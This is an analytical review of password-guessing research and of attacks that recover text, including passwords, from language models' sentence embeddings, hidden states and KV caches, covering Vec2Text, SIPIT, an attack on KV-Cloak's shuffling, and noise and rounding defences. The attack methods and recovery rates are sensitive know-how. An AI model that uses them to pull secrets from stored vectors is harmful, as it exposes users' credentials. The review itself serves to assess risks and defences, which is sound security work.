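A leaked collection reflects the rules of the website it came from. RockYou's short passwords show what people chose when a website had few password rules. Many would be too short for websites that now require twelve or fifteen characters, and the collection can't show how their owners would have lengthened them.

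The age of the passwords may matter less than it seems. Bonneau found that a cracking study from 1990 came close to the best possible attack on the Yahoo passwords of 2011, which suggests that habits had changed little in two decades. Since then, many people have started using password managers, which can generate random passwords. Recent collections should therefore contain more machine-made strings, but the increase cannot be measured from a compilation that mixes old and new entries.

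Many leaked passwords also protected accounts that their owners didn't care about. One of Hunt's subscribers recognised a password they had used ten to twenty years earlier for "throw away or unimportant accounts". The Yahoo result for people with stored payment cards suggests that passwords for important accounts would differ mainly in including fewer of the most popular choices. Some entries may never have been the listed person's password. One entry paired an old email address of Hunt's with an IP address from the other side of Australia, which Hunt had almost certainly never used as a password.

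Collections of cracked passwords have a more serious bias. When a thief steals well-protected hashes, only the passwords that somebody guesses become readable. The strong ones stay hidden, so people look more predictable than they are. *On the Economics of Offline Password Cracking* (2020) cites a group that recovered millions of passwords from the dating website Ashley Madison by guessing. The cracker's word list also affects the result. Bonneau describes two studies of the same stolen MySpace passwords in which a better list made guessing about a hundred times more efficient.

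### Why knowing English is not enough

In *When Intelligence Fails*, three small language models were poor at guessing passwords from personal details, even though they had read many names and ordinary words. The researchers gave each model the names, birth dates, hobbies, favourite words and other details of 20,000 invented users, and asked for ten guesses per user. No model guessed any password exactly, and the best, TinyLlama, was right for 1.34% of users when the researchers ignored capitals and punctuation.

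Conventional methods did much better than the language models. A program that combines a user's personal details succeeded for 24.5% of users within ten guesses. Of two methods that learn from example passwords, a Markov model, which predicts each character from the ones before it, reached 30.4%, and a probabilistic grammar, which learns templates such as a word followed by digits, reached 31.1%. The paper gives two different scores for a method based on simple rules, 21.9% and 33.07%, both far above the language models' scores.

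The size of the gap is doubtful because both the users and their passwords were invented. Markov models and grammars do not normally use personal details. If these two did not, their success rate of about 30% with ten guesses per account is far above what is possible for Yahoo accounts, where even the best ten guesses open less than 2%. The invented passwords were probably much more uniform than real ones, and the conventional methods may have succeeded because they resemble the program that generated the passwords. The three language models also have at most about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so their failure does not show what a large model could do.

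The proposed explanation is still plausible. A model learns from ordinary text that Marta is a name and that people are born in years such as 1984. To guess efficiently, it must also learn how often people combine the two, whether they shorten the year, and which combination to try first. *When Intelligence Fails* describes earlier work in which a neural network that learned password habits directly, from more than 100 million leaked passwords, outperformed older guessing methods.

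### How official advice changed

In 2006, the US standards agency NIST offered what it called a rough rule of thumb for estimating a password's strength, measured as entropy, from its length and the types of character in it. Bonneau found that such estimates were poor predictors of how hard passwords were to crack. NIST's current *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) says that entropy is difficult to estimate for passwords people choose and relies mainly on length instead.

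NIST also forbids websites to require mixtures of letters, digits and symbols. Its reason is that analyses of breached databases showed less benefit from such rules than expected, while the burden on users was severe. People meet the rules in predictable ways, by capitalising the first letter of a common word and adding a digit, then an exclamation mark if the website requires a symbol. Websites must not require regular password changes either, but they must force a change when there is evidence that a password has been compromised.

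NIST now requires passwords to have at least fifteen characters when they are the only protection, and at least eight when users must also prove their identity another way. The earlier minimum was eight, according to Enzoic, a security company. Websites must also let people use password managers, which can generate long random passwords.

Under NIST's new rules, a website must compare each new password with a blocklist of common, expected or compromised ones, which may include passwords from earlier breaches, dictionary words and the name of the service. It must compare the whole password, so a long passphrase is not rejected merely for containing a listed word. NIST sees little benefit in a very large list, because the list is meant to stop online guessing and websites must limit failed attempts anyway. This fits the Yahoo data, in which a short attack succeeds mostly by guessing a few popular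 passwords.

The argument is weaker for reused passwords. Someone who has a person's password from another website needs only one attempt, so a limit on failed attempts won't stop them. One of Hunt's subscribers was still using an eight-character password with upper- and lowercase letters, a digit and a symbol on active accounts when it appeared in the Synthient data. It had not previously been in Hunt's list of known leaked passwords, and a short blocklist of popular choices would not have included it either.

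## Recovering passwords from sentence embeddings

A sentence embedding stolen from a web shop's database gives a thief more information than a list of popular passwords, because the embedding model computed it from the customer's own text. It is hard to predict how much of a password's spelling the embedding preserves. Only one published experiment seems to have tested inversion, which reconstructs text from its embedding, on real passwords. Seputis and colleagues recovered more than a third of the easiest passwords with one inversion model and none with another.

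### Birth dates in ID numbers

Inversion is easiest when the attacker knows the format of the string. In *Privacy Risks of General-Purpose Language Models*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) generated 1,000 random ID numbers in the Chinese format, which has six digits for the place of residence, eight for the date of birth and then four more. They embedded these numbers with eight language models, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, and tried to recover the birth date from each embedding.

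Pan and colleagues recovered the dates without a program that writes text. They trained separate small classifiers for the year, month and day, so each had to choose among only about 100 years, 12 months or 30 days, rather than about 36,000 possible dates. Anyone who knows the format can also make up as many numbers as they need for training.

The first guess at the whole date was right for 6.1% of the ID numbers when the vectors came from Facebook's RoBERTa, the lowest rate among the models tested, and for 48.8% when they came from Transformer-XL, the highest. A blind guess would be right about once in 36,000 tries. The digits of an ID number mean nothing as language, so these vectors held information about spelling as well as meaning. However, Pan and colleagues took their embeddings from the last hidden state of general-purpose language models, and embedding models trained for search may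 keep less of the spelling.

Pan and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa leaked least because it builds its tokens from bytes, the units computers use to store characters. But GPT-2 does this too, and its vectors leaked 25.9% of the dates.

For Transformer-XL, the classifiers got the year right in 72.5% of cases, the month in 80.2% and the day in 83.9%. The product of these rates is 48.8%, the same as the rate for the whole date. The other models show nearly the same pattern, so errors in one part seem to have been largely independent of errors in the others. A string with more parts is then harder to recover completely, even if each part is just as easy to recover.

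A password has no fixed format that would narrow the search. Kugler, Münker and colleagues (2021) point out in *INVBERT*, a study of whether publishers can safely release vectors computed from copyrighted books, that recovering a birth date is easier than reconstructing text that could contain any token in the vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so even a four-token string has nearly 10¹⁸ possibilities.

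### How Vec2Text corrects its guesses

Vec2Text, the method of Morris and colleagues, does not require a known format. It first uses a language model trained on millions of pairs of texts and embeddings to generate a text from a given embedding. This first attempt is usually on the right subject but has many details wrong, and for 32-token Wikipedia passages it almost never matched the original exactly.

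A second model then corrects the attempt. The attacker embeds the attempt and gives this model the attempt, its embedding, the stolen embedding, and the difference between the two embeddings. The model writes a new version, and the attacker repeats the process with it.

In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, the original sentence gives an artist's name, profession, and date and place of birth. The first attempt to recover it had the right name but the wrong day, year and town. The second corrected the year but not the day or the town. The third differed from the original only by a missing comma, and the fourth was exact. The second attempt already had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the target, so the last corrections, which matter most for a password, depend on very small differences between vectors.

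Most of Vec2Text's success comes from these comparisons between embeddings. After many rounds of correction, it recovered 52% of the Wikipedia passages exactly, while a version that could not compare embeddings recovered only 4.2%. A wider search, which keeps several candidates in each round and continues with those closest to the target, raised the share from 52% to 92%. Starting from random tokens produced about as many exact matches as starting from the first model's attempt.

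Two other results from Morris and colleagues suggest that passwords should be difficult to recover. Vec2Text recovered 89% of full names in hospital notes, where other researchers had replaced the patients' names with invented ones, but it recovered only 26% of the notes exactly. In one note it changed the surname Arntson to Arpson. A reader could still connect that name with the patient, but a password with a similar error would not work. Vec2Text also recovered common words more reliably than rare ones, and it often got brackets and dashes wrong even though they were frequent in its training data.

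### Three thousand leaked passwords

Seputis and colleagues took 3,000 passwords from the 000webhost leak, 1,000 from each of three strength classes. They embedded each password on its own and tried to recover it with two inversion models that Morris and colleagues had published, neither of which was trained specifically on passwords. One inverts vectors from GTR-base, which anyone can download, and was trained on Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens. The other inverts vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and was trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens.

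The table gives the share of texts that each inversion model recovered exactly. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia for the GTR model and from web pages for the OpenAI model.

| Text | Average tokens | GTR inversion model | OpenAI inversion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy passwords | 3.5 | 0% | 36% |
| Medium passwords | 4.6 | 0% | 22% |
| Hard passwords | 11.2 | 0% | 4% |
| Ordinary text cut to 32 tokens | 32 | 94.0% | 4.8% |
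| Longer web passages | 81 | Not reported | 8.1% |

With 1,000 passwords in each class, chance could shift the 36% by about three percentage points either way and the 4% by about one, so the decline from easy to hard is real. Lucky guessing can't explain the 36%, because even the ten best guesses open fewer than 2% of Yahoo accounts, and this inversion model was trained on web pages, not on a list of popular passwords. So most of the information must have come from the vectors.

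Recovery rates depend heavily on the inversion model, so the table can't establish whether passwords are easier to recover than ordinary text, as they appear to be in the OpenAI column, or much harder, as they appear to be in the GTR column. Morris and colleagues had recovered 60.9% of 32-token web passages from the same OpenAI embedding model, using an inversion model trained for that length. They never released it, so Seputis and colleagues had to use the one trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, and recovered 4.8%. The 4.8% figure is therefore a poor measure of how well the embeddings protect ordinary text.

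Short questions from the website Quora are a fairer comparison with passwords. They average 15.7 tokens, and Morris and colleagues recovered 66% of them exactly. Seputis and colleagues concluded from the original experiment's logs that this result came from the 128-token OpenAI model, which also recovered 36% of the easy passwords. They repeated the Quora test and got a BLEU score of 95.1, compared with 95.5 in the original. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. In this comparison, ordinary text was easier to recover, even though the questions are more than four times as long as the easy passwords. But the password and Quora results come from separate experiments, and well-formed questions may be unusually easy to recover.

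### Why one inversion model recovered nothing

Seputis and colleagues suggest that the GTR model may have failed because it had too little training data. Morris and colleagues trained it on five million passages, while the collection used to train the OpenAI model has about 8.8 million, according to Elaasar and Lopes. That is less than twice as many, which seems too small a difference to explain the gap between 36% and zero. The kind of text may matter more, though nobody has tested this, since web pages probably contain more usernames, product codes and other odd strings than Wikipedia does.

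A mismatch in length is a better explanation. Every passage in the GTR model's training data was 32 tokens long, so none was as short as a password. In Seputis and colleagues' tests, both inversion models did best on texts of the length they had been trained on. The GTR model also did badly on Quora questions, with a BLEU score of 35.9, although the OpenAI model did better on them than on any other collection. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the GTR model scored only 38.5 on a collection of much longer financial texts.

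The same explanation doesn't fit the OpenAI model's results. It did well on 16-token questions, tolerably on easy passwords of three or four tokens, and badly on 32-token passages, even though these were the closest of the three to its training length. The researchers had truncated these passages from longer texts, often in mid-sentence, whereas the questions and passwords were complete. An inversion model trained mostly on complete passages may handle such fragments poorly, though Seputis and colleagues offer no firm explanation.

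Elaasar and Lopes provide some evidence against another possible explanation, that GTR vectors contain less information about spelling. They trained inversion models for GTR and two commercial embedding models on the same web passages, then tested them on short pieces of program code, which are full of symbols and unusual names. They recovered 6.0% of the code exactly from GTR vectors, compared with 7.0% and 9.8% from the commercial ones. This difference is too small to explain a complete failure on passwords.

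The GTR model's token F1 scores suggest that it came closer than the zeros imply. Token F1 measures, from 0 to 100, how far the output's tokens overlap with the original's, regardless of order. The GTR model scored 37, 21 and 3 for easy, medium and hard passwords, and the OpenAI model scored 36, 22 and 6. So the GTR model found about as many of the right tokens as the OpenAI model but never produced a complete password. A systematic fault could cause this, such as always adding something to the end or repeating part of the string. An attacker who noticed such a fault could perhaps correct for it, so the zeros do not show that GTR vectors are safe to store.

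The length of the search may also have affected the results. On Wikipedia passages, the GTR model's exact-match rate rose from 1% after one round of correction to 94% with the longest and widest search. Seputis and colleagues do not state how long they searched for each password.

### Length or strength?

The harder passwords were also longer, so the decline from 36% to 4% could be an effect of length alone. Suppose that an inversion model recovers each token with the same probability *q*, and that errors in different tokens are independent. The exact-match rate *r* for a string of *n* tokens is then *q* multiplied by itself *n* times, which gives

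$$q = r^{1/n}$$

Applied to the average lengths, this formula gives the following values for the OpenAI model.

| Text | Exact-match rate | Average tokens | Implied rate per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy passwords | 36% | 3.5 | 75% |
| Medium passwords | 22% | 4.6 | 72% |
| Hard passwords | 4% | 11.2 | 75% |
| Web text cut to 32 tokens | 4.8% | 31.8 | 91% |
| Quora questions | 66% | 15.7 | 97% |

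The implied recovery rate per token is almost the same for all three classes of password, so the number of tokens is enough to explain the decline. The inversion model got easy passwords exactly right far more often than the 32-token web passages, but its implied recovery rate per token was lower for passwords.

The token F1 scores show that this model of independent errors is too simple. If the OpenAI model recovered three quarters of all tokens, its F1 scores would be around 75. They are 36, 22 and 6, nearly the same as the exact-match rates. Each exact match counts as 100, so the failed attempts must have scored close to zero on average. A failed attempt with the OpenAI model would therefore rarely give a thief even part of the password.

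Randomness could still have contributed to the decline. The strength labels do not separate passwords that people made up from random strings. Of the two hard passwords that Seputis and colleagues print as examples, one is a long phrase without spaces that ends in a digit, like the invented PurpleKayakClubForever7, and the other looks random, like r7KdWq2ZtLm9XcVb. About 40 of the 1,000 hard passwords were recovered, and all of them could have been phrases, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone can recover a random access key from a sentence embedding. To separate the effects of length and randomness, researchers would need to compare chosen and random strings with the same number of tokens.

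A password in a support ticket would also share its vector with the rest of the message. This might make recovery harder, because the vector has to represent more text, or easier, because a whole sentence is closer to what inversion models train on. The closest evidence is that Vec2Text recovered 89% of the names in hospital notes, but names appear more often in a language model's training data than most passwords do.

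### Newer embedding models and other attacks

Many companies use the successors to OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. Elaasar and Lopes tested one of them, text-embedding-3-small, with a version of Vec2Text trained for it. On texts of 60 to 80 characters, Vec2Text recovered 47.4% of health-related requests exactly, 24.5% of general requests, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets. The four types of text ranked in the same order for the other two embedding models.

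Many of the health-related requests used stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to guess from a partial match. If so, passwords that follow common patterns should be easier to recover than random strings of the same length. But Elaasar and Lopes did not isolate the cause, and strings with the same number of characters can have different numbers of tokens. They also ignored capitalisation when counting matches, so mossykettle83 would count as a correct recovery of mossyKettle83, and their method would overstate recovery rates for passwords.

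Code is sometimes no harder to recover from embeddings than prose. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained Vec2Text on a mixture of search questions, web passages and forum answers. It reached a BLEU score of 67 on Python programming examples, 63 on text like its training data and only 10 on news stories. The programming examples may have included instructions in English, and the news stories were much longer than the other texts. Unfamiliar content is evidently only one of several things that make a text hard to recover.

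Vec2Text needs a separate inversion model for each embedding model. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) avoid this with ZSinvert, which works on any text embedding without such training and recovers what they call key semantic information. When Wang and colleagues ran it on slightly noisy vectors from the GTE-base embedding model, its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the originals but a BLEU score of only 1, meaning that the vectors were similar but the words were mostly different. An attack that recovers the gist of a text but not its exact wording is probably a much smaller threat to passwords, which have no gist.

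### Noise and rounding as defences

Companies that store embeddings can make inversion harder by altering the embeddings slightly. Adding random noise is a common approach, according to *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026). Morris and colleagues added a small random amount to every number in GTR vectors and measured the effect on inversion and search.

| Noise level | BLEU of recovered text | Search quality (0 to 1) |
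|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 0.302 |
| 0.001 | 72.3 | 0.302 |
| 0.01 | 10.3 | 0.296 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

At a noise level of 0.01, inversion nearly failed and search was only 2% worse. At 0.1, search was useless. Seputis and colleagues found the same trend on five collections of text, also with the best results at 0.01, and warn that the noise level needs careful tuning.

Noise disrupts Vec2Text's last corrections because they depend on small differences between vectors. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are about 0.14 apart. Wang and colleagues calculate that noise of 0.01 on each of 768 numbers moves a vector by about 0.28. If the embedding service also adds noise to the vectors of the attacker's own attempts, the two sources of noise combine to about 0.39, and the corrections follow the noise instead of the text.

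But an attacker who prepares for the noise can still recover much of the text. Wang and colleagues estimated the noise and removed it, then inverted the cleaned vectors. At a noise level of 0.01, ordinary Vec2Text had a BLEU score of 13, or 19 when trained on noisy vectors. The new method scored 49, compared with 63 on vectors without noise. Doubling the noise lowered its score only to 40. The earlier results therefore overstate how well noise protects against an attacker who knows that a company adds it.

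Seputis and colleagues also tested 8-bit quantisation, which rounds each number in a vector to one of 256 levels and needs no tuning. They used the GTR inversion model and tried two ways of spacing the levels, which gave almost identical results. The table shows the results for one of them.

| Collection | BLEU before | BLEU after | Search quality before | Search quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
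| ArguAna (debate arguments) | 59.1 | 19.0 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| FiQA (financial texts) | 38.5 | 16.0 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| NFCorpus (medical texts) | 63.1 | 20.7 | 0.246 | 0.245 |
| SciFact (scientific abstracts) | 56.6 | 24.2 | 0.261 | 0.256 |
| Quora (short questions) | 35.9 | 27.3 | 0.844 | 0.844 |

Search performance barely dropped, while BLEU fell by more than half on four of the five collections. It fell by only about a quarter on the Quora questions, which are the shortest texts and so the closest in length to passwords.

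The large drops are surprising, because rounding to 256 levels should change a vector very little. If the largest number in a GTR vector is about five times the typical one, the average rounding error is roughly 0.0004. That is less than half the noise level at which Morris and colleagues' score fell only from 80 to 72. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different texts and possibly different search lengths, but the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Seputis and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train an inversion model on rounded vectors.

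Pan and colleagues had less success with rounding and noise. They tested the two defences on genetic sequences and medical descriptions, using the older language models. Settings strong enough to reduce the attacker to random guessing also made the vectors much less useful for their intended tasks.

None of these defences has been tested on passwords. Seputis and colleagues tested both noise and quantisation against the GTR inversion model, which had recovered no passwords even from unaltered vectors. BLEU scores are also a poor guide to exact recovery. A reconstruction that scores 49 may reveal most of a sentence's meaning, but a password must be recovered exactly, so even imperfect noise might protect passwords better than it protects prose. However, the Quora result suggests that rounding may give very short texts less protection.

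## Recovering text from hidden states, and why rare tokens may be easier

Someone who obtains a support ticket's hidden states has a separate vector for every token, not just one for the whole text. With the right method, these vectors are enough to recover short texts exactly. Słowikowski and Majewski suggest that random passwords may be even easier to recover, but they base this on the errors of a weaker method, and other experiments give it little support.

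### Different texts, different states

Several steps inside a language model discard information when taken on their own. One of them rescales each vector, so two vectors that differ only in size come out the same. It therefore seemed likely that different texts would sometimes end up with the same hidden state, which would make exact recovery impossible. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this practically never happens. With probability one,

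$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

Here *s* and *s′* are any two texts up to the model's maximum length, θ stands for the weights, and *r* is the final hidden state at the last token. Mathematicians call such a mapping injective.

The proof starts with two different texts and the distance between their states, which depends on the model's weights. The model is made of very smooth functions, called real-analytic, so the squared distance is also a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that gives the two texts different states, so the function is not zero everywhere. Developers start from random weights, which have zero probability of falling in a set with no volume. Because there are finitely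 many texts up to the maximum length, the probability that any two of them share a state is also zero. A training step can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it cannot squash a region with volume into a set without volume, so the probability is still zero after training.

The result covers models that read from left to right, have smooth components and go through a finite number of ordinary training steps. Anyone can build an exception by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same vector. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended the proof to every layer but excluded some common training practices, such as clipping large updates and training at low numerical precision. Whether the guarantee holds when they are used is an open question.

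The proof also treats hidden states as exact real numbers, but computers store rounded ones. A hidden state in Meta's Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, they allow at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different states. The model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens amounts to about 17 bits per token, so there are more texts of 3,900 tokens than possible final states, and some of those texts must share one. There are far fewer short messages than possible states, so each short message containing a password could have its own.

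Searches have found no such collisions at normal precision. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final states of 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, in each of six models. They then took the ten texts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. The second test is more relevant to passwords because it includes texts that differ only in their last token.

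### Why a unique answer can be hard to find

Injectivity means that only one text fits a given hidden state, but this doesn't provide a quick way to find that text. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 3 × 10²³ strings of five tokens, the length of mossyKettle83. An attacker with only the last state might have to search all of them. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

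An attacker who has the state at every position needs far fewer trials. Each state depends only on its own token and the earlier ones, so the attacker can recover the tokens one at a time, and five tokens need at most about 250,000 trials. Nikolaou and colleagues' method, SIPIT, works this way and requires the model's weights. On GPT-2 small, it recovered all 100 texts of 20 tokens each, taking 28 seconds on average. Ten of the texts were random token sequences rather than sentences, and these are the closest thing in the study to random passwords.

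Noise can still defeat the method, because injectivity guarantees only that two states differ, not that they differ by much. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT succeeds if, at every position *t*,

$$\lVert e_t \rVert < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta_t$$

Here *e*ₜ is the error in the stolen state, and Δₜ is the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would produce at that position. If the error is larger, the stolen state may be closer to a wrong token's state. Nobody has proved a useful minimum for Δₜ. Among the 100,000 texts, the closest pair of states in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last.

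Rounding has a similar effect if it is coarse enough. When von Strauss rounded hidden states to 8 bits per number, no two sampled texts collided, but rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in deeper layers. Similar texts also had closer hidden states when the texts were longer.

Nikolaou and colleagues instead rounded the weights to 4 bits and found no collisions. SIPIT then recovered all 50 ten-token texts from two rounded models, with seven and eight billion parameters. Rounding is a mild test of noise, since an attacker who runs the same rounded model can reproduce its states.

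### Mistakes on "the" and "of"

Słowikowski and Majewski also worked on GPT-2 small and recovered texts one position at a time. Their method moves a point that need not match any real token through the space of token vectors until the model produces nearly the right hidden state, and only then chooses a real token near that point.

On ten-token web texts, the exact-match rate depended mainly on how much computation Słowikowski and Majewski put into the search. The configuration that used the least computation recovered 35% of 100 web texts and only 10% of 100 Wikipedia texts. A longer search recovered 66.9% of 450 web texts, and the most thorough one recovered 97.5% of 200. Słowikowski and Majewski credit the last improvement to considering more candidate tokens, but they also doubled the length of the search. In a separate test, a longer search alone raised the rate to about 84%.

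An attacker who has the model's weights can check whether this method recovered a password correctly without trying to log in. This matters because errors in a random password are hard to spot by eye, unlike errors in a sentence. The attacker runs the recovered text through the model and compares the resulting hidden states with the stolen ones. In failed recoveries, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger than in successful ones.

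In the 66.9% configuration, Słowikowski and Majewski counted 542 wrong tokens. Of these, 417 began a word, and the most frequent were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". They attribute this to the positions of the token vectors. Common function words lie close together and point in nearly the same direction, so if the search ends slightly off target, the nearest token may be the wrong one. Names, technical terms and digits are further apart, so the same small error still leads to the right token.

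This explanation is plausible for a search that ends at a free point, but the paper reports no measurement linking a token's distance from its neighbours to its error rate. It also lists "rare sub-word pieces" among the tokens that take longest to find, which doesn't fit well with rare tokens being easy to recover.

### From common words to passwords

If the method makes its mistakes on common tokens, and random passwords consist of uncommon ones, then random passwords should be easier to recover than ordinary text. Słowikowski and Majewski say only that their result "hints" at this.

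The evidence that common tokens are harder is weaker than the figure of 417 out of 542 makes it look. Most tokens in English text begin a word, so most errors would fall on them even if all tokens were equally difficult. "The" and the comma would also top the list because they occur so often. A fair comparison needs the error rate for each kind of token, but the paper gives only counts.

Errors also cause further errors, because the method uses the tokens it has already recovered to find the next one. The 542 errors occurred in about 149 of the 450 texts, an average of 3.6 per affected text. Only about 149 of them can have been the first in their text. The other 393 or so followed an earlier mistake, so they provide little evidence about which tokens are hard to recover.

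A random password is an unusual string, but that doesn't make its tokens unusual. A tokeniser is likely to split the invented key shop_9TqXw2vLb7Rm4HsC into many short pieces, such as single letters and digits, that are common in web addresses and product codes. Only their order is unusual. The geometric explanation depends on the position of each token's vector, which is the same in a password as in a sentence. It does favour passwords in one respect, because pieces from the middle of a string lack the space that marks the start of a word.

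A random password has more tokens than English text of the same length, so the whole password might not be easier to recover even if each token were. An exact-match rate of 66.9% on ten tokens implies a success rate of about 96% per token, if errors are independent. At that rate, an attacker would recover sixteen characters of English, or roughly four tokens, about 85% of the time. A random password of sixteen characters might take eleven tokens. To recover it 85% of the time, the attacker would need a success rate of about 98.5% per token, with less than half the error rate.

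The most serious objection comes from Słowikowski and Majewski's comparison. On the same 100 web texts, their middle configuration recovered 73%, their most thorough one 96%, and SIPIT all of them, at least 27 times as fast. The hidden states therefore contained enough information to recover the common words too. The difficulty with "the" and "of" came from the search method, so an attacker using SIPIT would recover common and rare tokens equally well. A difference could still appear in noisy states, where success depends on the distances Δₜ, but nobody has compared those distances for passwords and ordinary text.

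### Numbers, names and templates

In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, Politis and Pappas (2026) split GPT-2 between a user's device and a server, then tried to rebuild 256 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens each from the hidden states that the device sends to the server. With the split after the sixth layer, they recovered 94.2% of tokens but only 13.7% of whole passages. When the attacker could also read the gradients that the server returns during training, these rates rose to 97.4% and 37.8%.

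Politis and Pappas marked the names, numbers and identifiers in the passages before the attacks. The ranges below cover several attacks and two places to split the model.

| Kind of string | Number marked | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 716 | 67–97% |
| Numbers | 297 | 98–100% |
| Identifiers | 2 | 100% |

The high recovery rate for numbers is the best published evidence that short strings with little ordinary meaning are easy to recover from hidden states. But rarity is a poor explanation for it, because numbers in an encyclopedia are often years or small quantities. These are common and may take only one or two tokens, whereas many names take more. Two identifiers are too few to support any conclusion about access keys.

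Exact-match rates can also understate the risk to a password. In nearly half of the attempts to recover whole passages, the first token was wrong, and in about a third of those cases it differed from the correct token only by a leading space. These attempts count as failures, but an attacker could easily still use a password recovered with an extra space in front of it.

*LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) tests a simpler attack on three kinds of text. The attack decodes each hidden state separately, without checking whether the tokens fit together. The table compares its success with that of always guessing the most common token in the attacker's practice text.

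| Text | Tokens recovered | Correct by simple guess |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic clinical notes, written from templates | 100% | 6.3% |
| Program code | 64.9% | 20.3% |
| Wikipedia | 63.3% | 2.6% |

Politis and Pappas conclude that recovery depends on how regular the text is, which seems to contradict the idea that rare tokens are easier to recover. Medical terms are uncommon in general English, yet the attack recovered all of them, presumably because the templates repeat the same terms in the same places. The attacker learns to decode hidden states from practice text and would already have seen almost everything in the notes. Recovery may therefore depend on how similar the text is to the practice text, rather than on how common its words are in general English.

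The results for code don't fit a simple rule that more regular text is easier to recover. A single token makes up a fifth of the code, making it more repetitive than Wikipedia by that measure, but the attack did hardly any better on it. Assuming the attack recovered every copy of that token, it got about 56% of the remaining code right, compared with 62% of Wikipedia. It also did slightly worse on longer passages of code than on longer passages of Wikipedia. Code, with its symbols and invented names, is the closest of the three to password-like strings, and these results give no sign that it is easier to recover.

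The stronger attack recovered 94% of Wikipedia tokens at the same layer, so the 63% for Wikipedia also reflects the limits of the weaker attack more than what the hidden states contain. The result of comparing passwords with ordinary text could therefore depend on the attack, as it did with sentence embeddings.

### Larger models

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested models of up to 70 billion parameters. The table shows their results on 479 short texts with the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2. They used one method for the second layer and another for the deeper layers.

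| Layer (of 32) | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 88 |
| 8 | 48% | 83 |
| 16 | 32% | 69 |
| 24 | 27% | 75 |
| 32 | 4% | 56 |

Deep layers may still retain the text despite the decline. Dong and colleagues searched for all the tokens at once, which becomes unstable in deep models, whereas SIPIT recovers one token at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues found that SIPIT took only slightly longer on the last layer of GPT-2 than on the first. It also recovered short texts perfectly from models as large as this one.

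Dong and colleagues rebuilt a 4,112-token medical query from the middle layer of Llama-3 with a token F1 of 87, but they recovered none of their long texts exactly. The method designed for shallow layers had a token F1 of 88 at layer 8, but an exact-match rate of only 6%. In one of those texts, the date 2/2/2017 came out as "två017". One example proves little, but digits and slashes were evidently not always easy to recover.

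Some of the errors replaced English words with Russian or Korean ones. A reader would notice a Korean word in an English sentence and could often guess the original, but in a random password the surrounding characters give no clue to what is missing.

Dong and colleagues also trained a separate model to translate hidden states into text without needing access to the target model's weights. It reached a token F1 of 82 on texts of about 1,000 tokens. Such a model learns from texts similar to the victim's, so it would probably do better on passwords that follow familiar patterns than on random keys.

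Attackers can also do without the weights by sending texts through the model and learning which hidden states they produce. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) tested this on systems in which several people's computers each run part of a model, and the attacker runs one part. An attacker who could send unlimited texts recovered more than 90% of the tokens in other users' messages, and one who could send only a small number typically recovered more than half.

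The approach works because a hidden state reflects its own token much more than earlier tokens, particularly in the early layers. When Luo and colleagues changed "dog" to "cat" in a sentence, the state at that position changed far more than the states after it. A mistake on one token therefore hardly affects the recovery of the next. With a 90% chance of recovering each token, an attacker would recover a whole five-token password about 59% of the time and an eleven-token one about 31%.

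### A test that included passwords

Only one of these studies tried to identify passwords, and it used vectors closely related to hidden states. A language model stores two more vectors, called a key and a value, for each token in every layer to avoid repeating work. Companies often move these stored vectors, known as the KV cache, between machines. In many models, a first-layer value vector depends only on its own token, so anyone with the public weights can look up which token produced it.

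One protection, KV-Cloak, transforms these vectors with secret settings and shuffles their order within blocks, typically of 16 tokens. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can submit text for which the roughly 21 trillion possible orderings of a 16-token block produce only 16 distinguishable results. The differences between those results reveal the secret settings. In tests on 3,000 real chatbot prompts and eleven models, the attack recovered every token in the complete blocks.

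It did not recover the order of the tokens within a block. Yi and colleagues used a language model to guess the order, and only one of 602 prompts came out completely right. Losing the order protects a long key much better than a short password, because five different tokens can be arranged in 120 ways and eleven in about 40 million. A language model also has little basis for preferring one arrangement of random characters to another.

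For the password test, Yi and colleagues invented 100 requests, each containing a password, card number, Social Security number, medical record number, name or address. They gave the attacker the rest of each request and a list of 100 possible values, one of them correct. The attacker picked the right value in 97.5% of cases, compared with 1% for random guessing. The few failures came from pairs of values containing the same tokens in a different order.

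The attacker only had to recognise the password on a list, which is much easier than recovering an unknown one. The test had only 16 or 17 cases of each kind. Accuracy was high for all six kinds, so the test is not evidence that passwords leak more readily than names or addresses.

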